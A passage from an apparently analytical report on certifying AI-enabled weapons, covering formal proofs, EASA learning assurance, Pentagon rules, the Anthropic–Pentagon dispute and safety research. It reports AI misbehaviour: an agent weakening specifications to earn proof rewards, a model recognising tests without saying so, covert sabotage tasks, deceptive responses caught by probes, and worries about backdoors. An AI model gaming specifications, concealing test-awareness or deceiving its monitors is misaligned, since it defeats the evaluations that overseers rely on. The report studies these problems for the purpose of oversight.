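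The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that state what the code should do and how the processor works, and people have to trust that these lines are correct. A mistake in them can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose a weapon's specification is "if the recogniser reports a civilian, the weapon does not fire". A weapon whose recogniser never reports civilians would satisfy it. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs would also have a reason to weaken a difficult specification, another case of specification gaming. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by accepting only proofs of a specification that has already been approved.

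AI-written proofs could therefore make some parts of a weapon much more predictable, but not others.

| Part of the weapon | Property a developer could prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads maps and messages | No input can crash it or corrupt its memory | Whether the map is accurate |
| Launch approval | No launch command without a valid, unexpired approval | Whether the person approved the right target |
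| Geofence and timer | The backup takes over before a limit | Navigation errors, wind |
| Small network that steers by distance and speed | Rules like property 3 | Sensor errors, and whether the rules are enough |
| Image recogniser | Tiny changes to chosen images do not change the label | Whether the label is right in a new place |

The upper rows matter because bounded effects depend on the geofence, the timer and the approval check working every time, even when an enemy is trying to break into them. In a DARPA programme that ended in 2017, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. A team of hackers given control of one part of the mission computer could not use it to reach the software the helicopter needed to fly. If proofs took less work, ordinary weapon developers could aim for the same standard.

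AI-generated proofs could also help with frequent software updates like the X-62A team's, because no army could repeat months of trials after every change. A developer could have an AI redo the proofs overnight, and reviewers would need to read only the changes to the specification. A retrained recogniser would still need new tests, since no specification describes what it is supposed to recognise.

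A proof would not have prevented the second Patriot shootdown either, if Hawley's account is right. The launcher did what its designers intended, so a proof that the software followed its specification would have succeeded, but the officer who gave the order would still have needed to know what the specification was.

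## Civil aviation's rules for assuring machine learning

A formal proof needs a written property to prove, and nobody can write one that defines which arrangements of pixels are a runway. Companies still want to use networks that recognise runways in aircraft, so civil regulators have had to decide what other evidence to accept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, calls its approach learning assurance. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained system must also meet its requirements and cope with inputs it has not seen before.

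### Why tracing code to requirements does not work

Engineers assure ordinary airborne software under a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write a few lines of code for each. If an alarm must sound below 1,000 feet, an auditor can find the line that compares the height with 1,000, and a tester can try 999, 1,000 and 1,001 feet. Engineers also trace each line of code back to a requirement. A line that serves no requirement may do something nobody asked for, so they have to justify it or delete it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run.

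A trained network can pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. The program that runs it is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, which an auditor can easily trace. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. Structural coverage also stops being useful. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

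EASA therefore keeps the old methods for the aircraft as a whole and for the code that runs the network, and adds new steps for the data and the training. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes the diagram a W.

### Learning assurance for a runway detector

EASA developed many of these steps with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up whose network finds runways in camera images. EASA published their first joint study in 2020 and a second report in 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published another study of the system in 2022, which included flight tests. The system is meant for small private aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight and good visibility. The network locates the runway's corners, and ordinary software works out how far the aircraft is from the correct glide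 path. The pilot sees the result on a display and flies the landing.

The developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions for which they design the system and in which they show that it works. For the runway detector, the parameters include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. EASA wants experts to review the list and the range of each parameter.

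The next requirements cover the data, including where each image came from and how accurate its labels must be. Daedalean's annotators marked the four runway corners in every image. Several people labelled and checked the images independently, and the company reviewed the labels using an international standard for sampling inspection. It also recorded every change to an image, such as a contrast adjustment, so that others could reproduce it.

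The data must then be complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning that conditions appear in the same proportions as in use. Developers can check completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the images in every combination. Eight parameters with ten intervals each give 100 million combinations, so most would be empty. When developers evaluate the trained network, EASA asks them to cover every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations, so there are only 2,800 to cover, and one image counts towards 28 of them. Covering only pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, haze and a steep approach.

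Developers can check representativeness by comparing the distribution of altitudes in the data with the distribution they expect in use. They cannot do the same for everything in a picture because, as EASA notes, nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. Daedalean also used a detector of unfamiliar images, but such detectors have the weaknesses described in the discussion of the Patriot. To find more concrete methods, the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA managed. Its results suggest that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work on each case.

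A separate group created Daedalean's test set, and the developers had no access to it. The company also split the data by runway and landing, so it could test the network on runways missing from the training images. That is a much harder test than the standard one for MSTAR radar images, where the same individual vehicles appear in both the training and test sets.

EASA demands less of the training itself. Developers record the network's design, the loss function and the training curves, then train again on slightly different data to check that the results are similar. They must freeze the weights, because EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service. Daedalean trained its network with open-source software on commercial graphics processors. It made little attempt to show that these tools were trustworthy, because it relied mainly on tests of the finished network.

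To verify the trained network, developers measure its errors on the test set, add sensor noise, and try difficult cases such as fog and images from outside the domain. Daedalean set limits on the errors over a sequence of frames and calculated how an error in locating the runway's corners would affect the aircraft's estimated position. It also mapped which parts of an image influenced the network most, which could reveal a shortcut such as reliance on a nearby building. In flight, the system turns off its guidance when an image looks unfamiliar or its estimated uncertainty is high. According to a press release published by AVweb (2022), the system identified both trained and untrained runways under challenging conditions, but the company had an interest in describing the results favourably.

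Finally, developers repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer. They often have to convert or compress the network to fit it, and different processors can round numbers differently, as Lockheed Martin's engineers found with their dogfighting agent. EASA requires developers to run the same test set on the converted network and explain any difference in the results. Daedalean did not reach this step. Its flight tests used uncertified commercial graphics processors, which existing hardware guidance does not fully cover. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) added an appendix on the difficulty of certifying such chips.

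The case is a demonstration and not an approval. Among other gaps, the studies did not set out all the requirements a real application would need.

### How loose the generalization bounds are

EASA also wants developers to provide generalization bounds, which limit how much a network's error in use can differ from its error during development. The classic kind depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of images that networks of the chosen design could sort into two groups in every possible way. A network family with a high d can fit almost any labels, so a good fit to the training data proves little. With n training images, the version in EASA's concept paper puts the gap between the two error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

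√[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

If d is 100,000, n is one million and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.55. A network that made no errors in training might then be wrong up to 55 per cent of the time in use. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. A realistic bound would usually be even looser, because d tends to grow with the number of weights and image networks often have millions. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are "often too large" for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

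Developers can get a tighter bound by testing on images that played no part in training, because the bound then does not depend on the network's complexity. With m independent images, the true error rate is above the measured one by less than √[ln(1/δ)/(2m)], with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result. With 15,000 images and the same δ as before, the margin is one percentage point. Daedalean combined the two approaches, but EASA's account of the case does not include a figure for the resulting bound.

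The 15,000 images have to be independent, but neighbouring frames from one landing are nearly identical. If the images came from only 50 landings, and the network did equally well on every frame within a landing, the bound would be 17 percentage points. Both formulas also assume that the images the network processes in use come from the same source as those used in development. They therefore leave out the difference between old and new conditions, which accounted for most of the loss of accuracy in the Chinese radar tests.

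Even a bound of one percentage point is far from aviation's numerical targets. On an airliner, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must normally occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators require stricter development methods for more critical software, rather than asking developers to demonstrate that figure by testing. The assurance levels run from A, where an error could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). This approach works less well for a learned component, which can make mistakes at a measurable rate even when its code is correct.

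### The rules in late 2026

EASA's concept paper is guidance, which the agency can apply to individual projects through special conditions. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications in notice NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on this first part of a two-stage proposal. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as proposed. The agency had also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and operations that may have no person present, and comments were due by 12 August.

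Manufacturers would prefer a single standard that both EASA and the FAA accept. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have a joint committee working on one, ED-324/ARP6983. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

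The first issue will cover only networks with fixed weights that learned from labelled examples, and only at level C or below. EASA has the same upper limit for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network instead of how the finished product performs. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

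These limits could exclude even the runway detector. EASA's analysis assumes that the detector's errors could contribute to a hazardous failure. On an airliner, that would normally require level B, but the rules for small private aircraft are more lenient.

### What the Pentagon requires

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and EASA does not certify military aircraft. In the United States, the closest equivalent for weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. The weapon must work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour,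 and after a software change they must check that the safety features still work.

The directive ties the amount of evidence required to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive their review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The Pentagon added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025. None of these documents sets a general maximum error rate or minimum number of trials.

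The Pentagon's directive addresses enemy action more fully than EASA's scheme does. EASA asks for some tests with deliberately misleading inputs, but its operational design domain is mainly a list of natural conditions such as weather and light. EASA's scheme is much more specific about data, though. A weapon developer could satisfy the directive's wording without withholding the test set from the people who train the network or counting the images for each condition.

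The two schemes also differ in who can refuse approval. In civil aviation it is EASA, which neither builds nor buys the aircraft it certifies. The Pentagon's director of operational testing is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but the department can still field a weapon after a critical report. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of the office's staff.

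### The requirements applied to a weapon

| Civil requirement | Runway detector | Learned target recogniser | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the operational design domain | Weather, light, position | The same, plus terrain and types of target | Yes, but the enemy can push the weapon outside it |
| Trace and check the data | Anyone can see the runway's corners | Experts can label vehicle types, but not always their military status | Mostly |
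| Cover the whole domain | Developers can fly to more runways | Few images of enemy vehicles, and no access to the war zone | Partly |
| Match the proportions in use | Flight records are available | Civilians flee or return, and the enemy moves | Hardly |
| Keep an independent test set | Hold back some runways | Hold back some sites and individual vehicles | Yes |
| Test on the final hardware | Same test set on the aircraft's computer | Same test set on the weapon's computer | Yes |
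| Monitor errors in service | Other navigation systems provide a comparison | Often nobody can inspect what the weapon hit | Partly |
| Meet a numerical failure target | Regulators set it | No treaty sets one | Only if a state chooses a figure |

The enemy affects several of these rows. Nobody disguises a runway to defeat a landing system, but an army that captures a recogniser, or works out how it behaves, can look for a disguise that defeats it within every stated range of light, weather and angle. Conditions would still appear to fall within the domain, even though the measured error rate would no longer apply. Developers can add to the domain only the kinds of camouflage they know about.

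Civil aviation also learns from its mistakes more easily than armies do. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish their findings. But after a military strike, the target may lie in enemy territory, the recordings may be classified, and the people who know what the target was may be dead. After the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18, investigators could not determine who had ordered the launch.

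### The case for borrowing the scheme

Armed forces already borrow from civil aviation. Many military aircraft use software developed under DO-178C, and European defence ministries have modelled common airworthiness rules on EASA's. Learning assurance would address some of the failures described earlier. If the developers of the US Air Force's missile recogniser had written down its domain as one sensor, one missile and an oblique view, it would have been clear that the second test was outside it. Testing the radar networks on whole sites held back from training would have exposed many of those that relied on the ground around the vehicle.

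Borrowing from aviation's rules could also help with reviewing software updates to weapons. EASA requires an impact assessment before a developer reuses a trained network for another application, including a comparison of the old and new domains. The delegates in Geneva have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new legal review. An assessment like EASA's would give reviewers evidence about what had changed, but it would not settle that question.

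The main objection to the scheme is that it certifies safe flight but not lawful effects. The scripted munition in the airport example could work as designed and still destroy the civilian radar. An engineer considering only the aircraft's safety would not list that as a failure, so none of the later steps would test for it.

A state could add "attack on a civilian object" to the list of catastrophic failures, and developers would then have to derive requirements, data and tests from it. This would work where sensors can distinguish the objects, such as a tank from a bus. It would not work for a tank whose crew has just surrendered without any visible sign, or for judging whether the expected harm is excessive. A certificate could support the claim that a recogniser identifies a type of tank with a known error rate in open country, by day and from certain angles, but someone would still have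 to judge whether attacking that tank is lawful.

If civilian deaths were added to the list, a recogniser whose mistakes could kill civilians would need level A or B, where EASA does not yet accept learned components. An army that applied the civil scheme strictly could not, for now, let a learned recogniser choose targets by itself where civilians might be present. It could more easily justify using one in empty desert, or using one to advise an operator who has the time and information to check its output.

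A certificate's legal value would depend heavily on whether the commander is told which domain it covers. A commander who sees only the word "certified" might reasonably trust the weapon in a town where nobody had tested it, and would then have a fairly good claim to an honest and reasonable mistake. One question EASA suggests regulators ask an applicant is "What should the system not be used for?" An Article 36 reviewer could ask the developer the same question and pass the answer on with the weapon. If the answer ruled out towns, a commander who had read it and used the weapon in one anyway would find it much harder to call the mistake reasonable.

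## Safety research that could make weapons more predictable

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Early in 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses Claude was not ready for, and the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts.

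### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to supply the company's models for fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital to the defence of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the systems' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today".

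Amodei didn't give Claude's error rate or say what rate would have changed his mind, so a reader cannot tell how far Claude falls short. He told the Pentagon by email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A legal reviewer would want to see the evidence behind that understanding, but much of it is probably available only to the developer.

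Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A Pentagon memo of 2 March gave the reasons: Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

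In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026), but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law. The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

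The Californian case produced useful evidence about testing, although neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to control a weapon. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access or change a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. The judge noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

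The judge's point about drift is only partly reassuring, because a frozen model's error rate can still rise if conditions in the war change. The government's argument about hidden biases was stronger than its record suggests, because realistic prompts can easily miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that there are limits to how far the Pentagon can evaluate them. This argument is awkward for a state that reviews its weapons, because those reviews would face the same limits. It would also apply to every vendor, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

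The contract also separated Anthropic's knowledge of how Claude fails from the Pentagon's knowledge of how it uses Claude. Anthropic knows the most about the failures, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and could not have enforced its usage policy by technical means. The Pentagon has to discover many of the failures for itself. Joint research might have combined what the two know.

### What each line of research would make predictable

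Such research could aim at several things, and they would not all help with the same part of the legal demand.

| Research direction | What success would look like | Reading it would mainly serve |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | The error rate from the test range holds in a new place | Statistical predictability |
| Calibrated abstention | The weapon holds fire when it is likely to be wrong | Statistical predictability |
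| Interpretability and internal monitoring | Reviewers find shortcuts, and a monitor flags a bad decision before the weapon acts | Statistical and, in part, instance predictability |
| Goal specification | The system pursues what its designers meant, even in new conditions | Statistical predictability of outcomes |
| Run-time limits | No action crosses a stated limit | Bounded effects |
| Test methods | Testers measure rare errors with few trials | Statistical predictability |

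Most of this work would lower or measure a system's error rate. Only run-time limits would protect civilians if the measured rate turned out to be wrong.

### Robustness and abstention

Methods designed to make image recognisers robust have a disappointing record. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many of them on seven image collections in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) and found that, after equally careful tuning, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. In Shaya's 2026 radar tests, removing most of the background raised accuracy in new scenes by only 8 percentage points.

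Weapon developers also lack an agreed standard for how much loss of performance is acceptable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international standards to include performance thresholds for changed surroundings, but they suggest no figures. Even a lenient threshold would be hard to meet. Every method that Liu and colleagues tried on the Chinese collection would have failed a requirement to identify half the vehicles correctly after a change of scene.

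Abstention has produced more encouraging numbers, at least for language models. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one and gave almost as many correct answers. A weapon that improved as much would carry out far fewer wrongful attacks. But 54 per cent of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong (26 out of 48), so a system that abstains also needs to be accurate when it does answer.

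Abstention depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the detectors discussed with the Patriot do this badly when an unfamiliar object resembles a known one. An enemy that learns that a weapon holds fire on unfamiliar objects can also paint its tanks to look unfamiliar. This would not itself kill anyone, but the weapon's users would be tempted to lower the threshold for firing, which would also remove some of the protection for civilians.

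### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a network lead to its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating these numbers into English. It starts with an activation h, the list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at some point. One copy of the model describes h in words. A second copy is given only this description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing ĥ. Both copies are trained to make ĥ close to h. The descriptions become more informative during training because leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse.

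This training does not require the descriptions to be true when a person reads them, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore checked their main examples with other methods. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

That finding matters for any weapon built around a language model. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test score is not evidence of how it will behave in use. A small network that labels radar images cannot recognise a test, so it does not have this problem.

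A simpler method is to train a detector, called a probe, directly on the activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research set a probe to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. At that setting, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 91 per cent of the alarms would be false. The researchers considered the probe's performance too weak for a robust defence.

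Anthropic similarly considers its own interpretability tools not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less, and investigators need other ways to find out why a model misbehaved. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

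These shifts bear on the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and explain. If the proposal required a complete account of how the software works, it would rule out every large network for now, since two of the best-equipped teams in the field have stopped making such an account their main aim. A legal reviewer can often work with less, such as knowing which shortcuts a recogniser relies on.

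A working monitor would also come closer to instance predictability than anything else in the table, because it could warn about a particular decision. The warning would come just before the attack, too late to help a commander decide whether to launch but early enough to abort. The monitor would therefore have to run on the weapon's own computer and be able to stop an attack. The Pentagon's version of Claude has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but the safeguard cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The language-model results also have not been repeated on military image recognisers, whose errors usually involve no deception that a probe could detect.

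Simmons-Edler and colleagues rank real-world performance above interpretability, which they call "poorly standardized for complex models". That order seems right for most legal purposes. But the value of a performance test depends on the conditions it covers, and interpretability research can help identify conditions that nobody had thought to test.

### Written goals and enforced limits

In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023, selected from 10,354 search results. They concluded that attempts to turn humanitarian law and rules of engagement into weapons software had mostly failed because of the complexity, and that no practical method could reproduce the judgements involved in proportionality.

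Most of those studies predate language models that can read a rule in plain English. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason, before acting, about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task. The rate of covert actions in a wide range of tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

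Even a model that followed written rules perfectly would have no formula for deciding when harm is excessive. Developers could train it on past decisions, but reasonable commanders disagree about hard cases, so there are no agreed answers to score it against. The model might write a persuasive proportionality assessment for an attack that most military lawyers would reject.

Limits enforced from outside the model, like those of Guardrails on the X-62A, avoid some of these difficulties. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing limits on legal authority in a similar way. An independent registry would link each AI agent, including any autonomous weapon, to a responsible person. Before the agent acted, software would check the action against a machine-readable legal document, which in defence could be the mission plan. The responsible person could revoke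 the agent's authority at any time.

Some clauses in such a document would be fixed conditions, such as an area or an expiry time, and would bound effects much as a geofence does. Others would need software to interpret their wording in the circumstances, and that software could make the same mistakes as the agent it was checking. Revocation also requires a working data link, which an enemy will try to jam. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions, so there are no results yet to compare with those of Guardrails.

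### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

Better test methods could reduce the very large number of trials needed to measure rare errors. One approach, called importance sampling, is to test mostly in difficult situations and then correct for how often those situations occur in use. If P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use and f(x) is how often the system fails in it, the overall failure rate is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all situations. A tester can choose situations with different frequencies Q(x), as long as each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x).

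Suppose a recogniser fails only when a lorry carries a long pipe that looks like a gun barrel. One lorry in 1,000 does, and the recogniser mistakes a tenth of those for tanks, so the overall error rate is one in 10,000. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take about a million randomly chosen lorries. If the testers show the recogniser only lorries with pipes, 900 are enough, and they can divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

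Shuo Feng and colleagues applied a learned version of this idea to self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test, and estimated that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing by ordinary driving. Armies could adapt the method, since they already do much of their testing in simulators.

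Weapons testers don't know P(x), the probability of each situation. Traffic engineers can measure how often drivers cut in, but nobody knows before a war how many lorries will carry pipes. If one lorry in ten turns out to carry pipes, because people are repairing a bombed water system, the error rate is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The measured failure rate for lorries with pipes would still be valid if nothing else had changed. Testers should therefore report the rate for each difficult situation separately, so that a commander can combine them with local information. The method also works only if the testers, or the program that searches for difficult situations, include the relevant ones.

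### What public programmes have produced

DARPA has paid for much of this research. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested explanations on more than 10,000 people. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of reading them could also make performance worse. These results are more discouraging for an operator who has a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew had, than for a legal reviewer who has months.

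Another programme, Assured Autonomy, worked on learned systems that control vehicles. In one demonstration, engineers added independent monitors and a simple safety controller to a Boeing network that used camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. The combined system kept a simulated aircraft safe even when the network was faulty. The result supports run-time limits, but a taxiing aircraft can stop, and many weapons have no equally safe fallback.

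A third program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), studied deliberate attacks on machine learning. It produced free software for testing defences against them and a public collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors, both of which civilian researchers can use.

More recent programmes concentrate on measurement. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can do, beyond its average score. ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it. SABER, which began in 2025, is building a team to test AI-enabled battlefield systems with physical, electronic and cyber attacks. It is the closest match to the Pentagon's requirement that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. Its findings about real systems will probably stay secret because an enemy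 could use them. Civilian researchers may therefore learn little from the most realistic tests.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for a more theoretical approach, guaranteed safe AI. The work is aimed at civilian uses.

### Should safety researchers work on this?

The first argument for this research is that it could protect people near the target. A recogniser that mistakes fewer buses for tanks will kill fewer bus passengers, whatever one thinks of the army that uses it. Hegseth's remark about other vendors also suggests that a safety-minded company's refusal will not keep frontier models out of weapons. The methods are also largely the same as in civilian work. Feng's team developed its tests for cars, but an army could already use them, and a hospital would benefit just as much as an army from a network that detected unfamiliar data.

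But total civilian deaths may not fall even if each attack kills fewer civilians. If better software halves the civilian deaths per attack, and an army that trusts it carries out three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. The number of attacks might instead stay the same, or the new weapon might replace artillery that would have killed more people. No published evidence shows which of these is most likely, and the answer probably differs from war to war.

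Opponents of such research add that unreliability is now one of the main reasons not to field fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's statement relies partly on this reason. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the statement, a commenter called quinn noticed that Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on political principle, but considers autonomous weapons "not wrong but early". On that reading, the joint research Amodei offered would have helped to remove his own company's objection. This is a fair reading of his sentence about reliability, but a lower error rate alone would not remove his other point, about oversight and human judgement.

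Armies have sometimes fielded weapons without waiting for them to be reliable, which weakens the opponents' argument. The US Army took the Patriot to Iraq even though testers had seen it mistake aircraft for missiles. The effect of safety research also depends on its kind. Robustness research helps whoever wants to field a weapon, because it makes the weapon work in more places. But a good test can give a reviewer grounds to reject the weapon as easily as to approve it, and a geofence makes the weapon less useful to a commander who wants to search a whole province.

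Ordinary progress in AI may also be mistaken for safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. For calibration, the result depended on the measure. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, closely tracked capability, but a measure of calibration error alone did not. A model that is right more often usually gets a better Brier score, so a laboratory could report an improved score as a safety gain even if its model was as overconfident as before.

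Both safety and capability improvements can save lives, but the distinction matters to research funders because developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve general capability. Robustness to distribution shift is the hardest research direction to classify, since larger models and more data are often the best way to improve it. Run-time limits are the easiest to classify as safety work, because they do not make the underlying model more capable.

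In their 2025 position paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject both a blanket ban and the view that existing policy is enough. They would prohibit AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from commanding human soldiers. For other weapons that use AI, they want a standing international forum in which researchers help to set test standards. Each government would test its own weapons, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. They also warn that the overlap between civilian and military research, which supporters of the research welcome, may lead governments to restrict what AI researchers publish and where they travel, because civilian advances are so easy to turn to military use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want universities and companies to disclose military funding, keep civilian and military staff and models apart, and let researchers choose whether to take part.

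Their proposal would give researchers a way to influence weapons without building them. It is weak because membership would be voluntary and governments would assess their own weapons, so a state whose weapon failed could choose not to disclose it. The two halves of the proposal also conflict. A researcher needs to know how current target recognisers fail in combat to set a realistic threshold for one, and armies usually share that information only with people who have security clearances and accept limits on what they publish.
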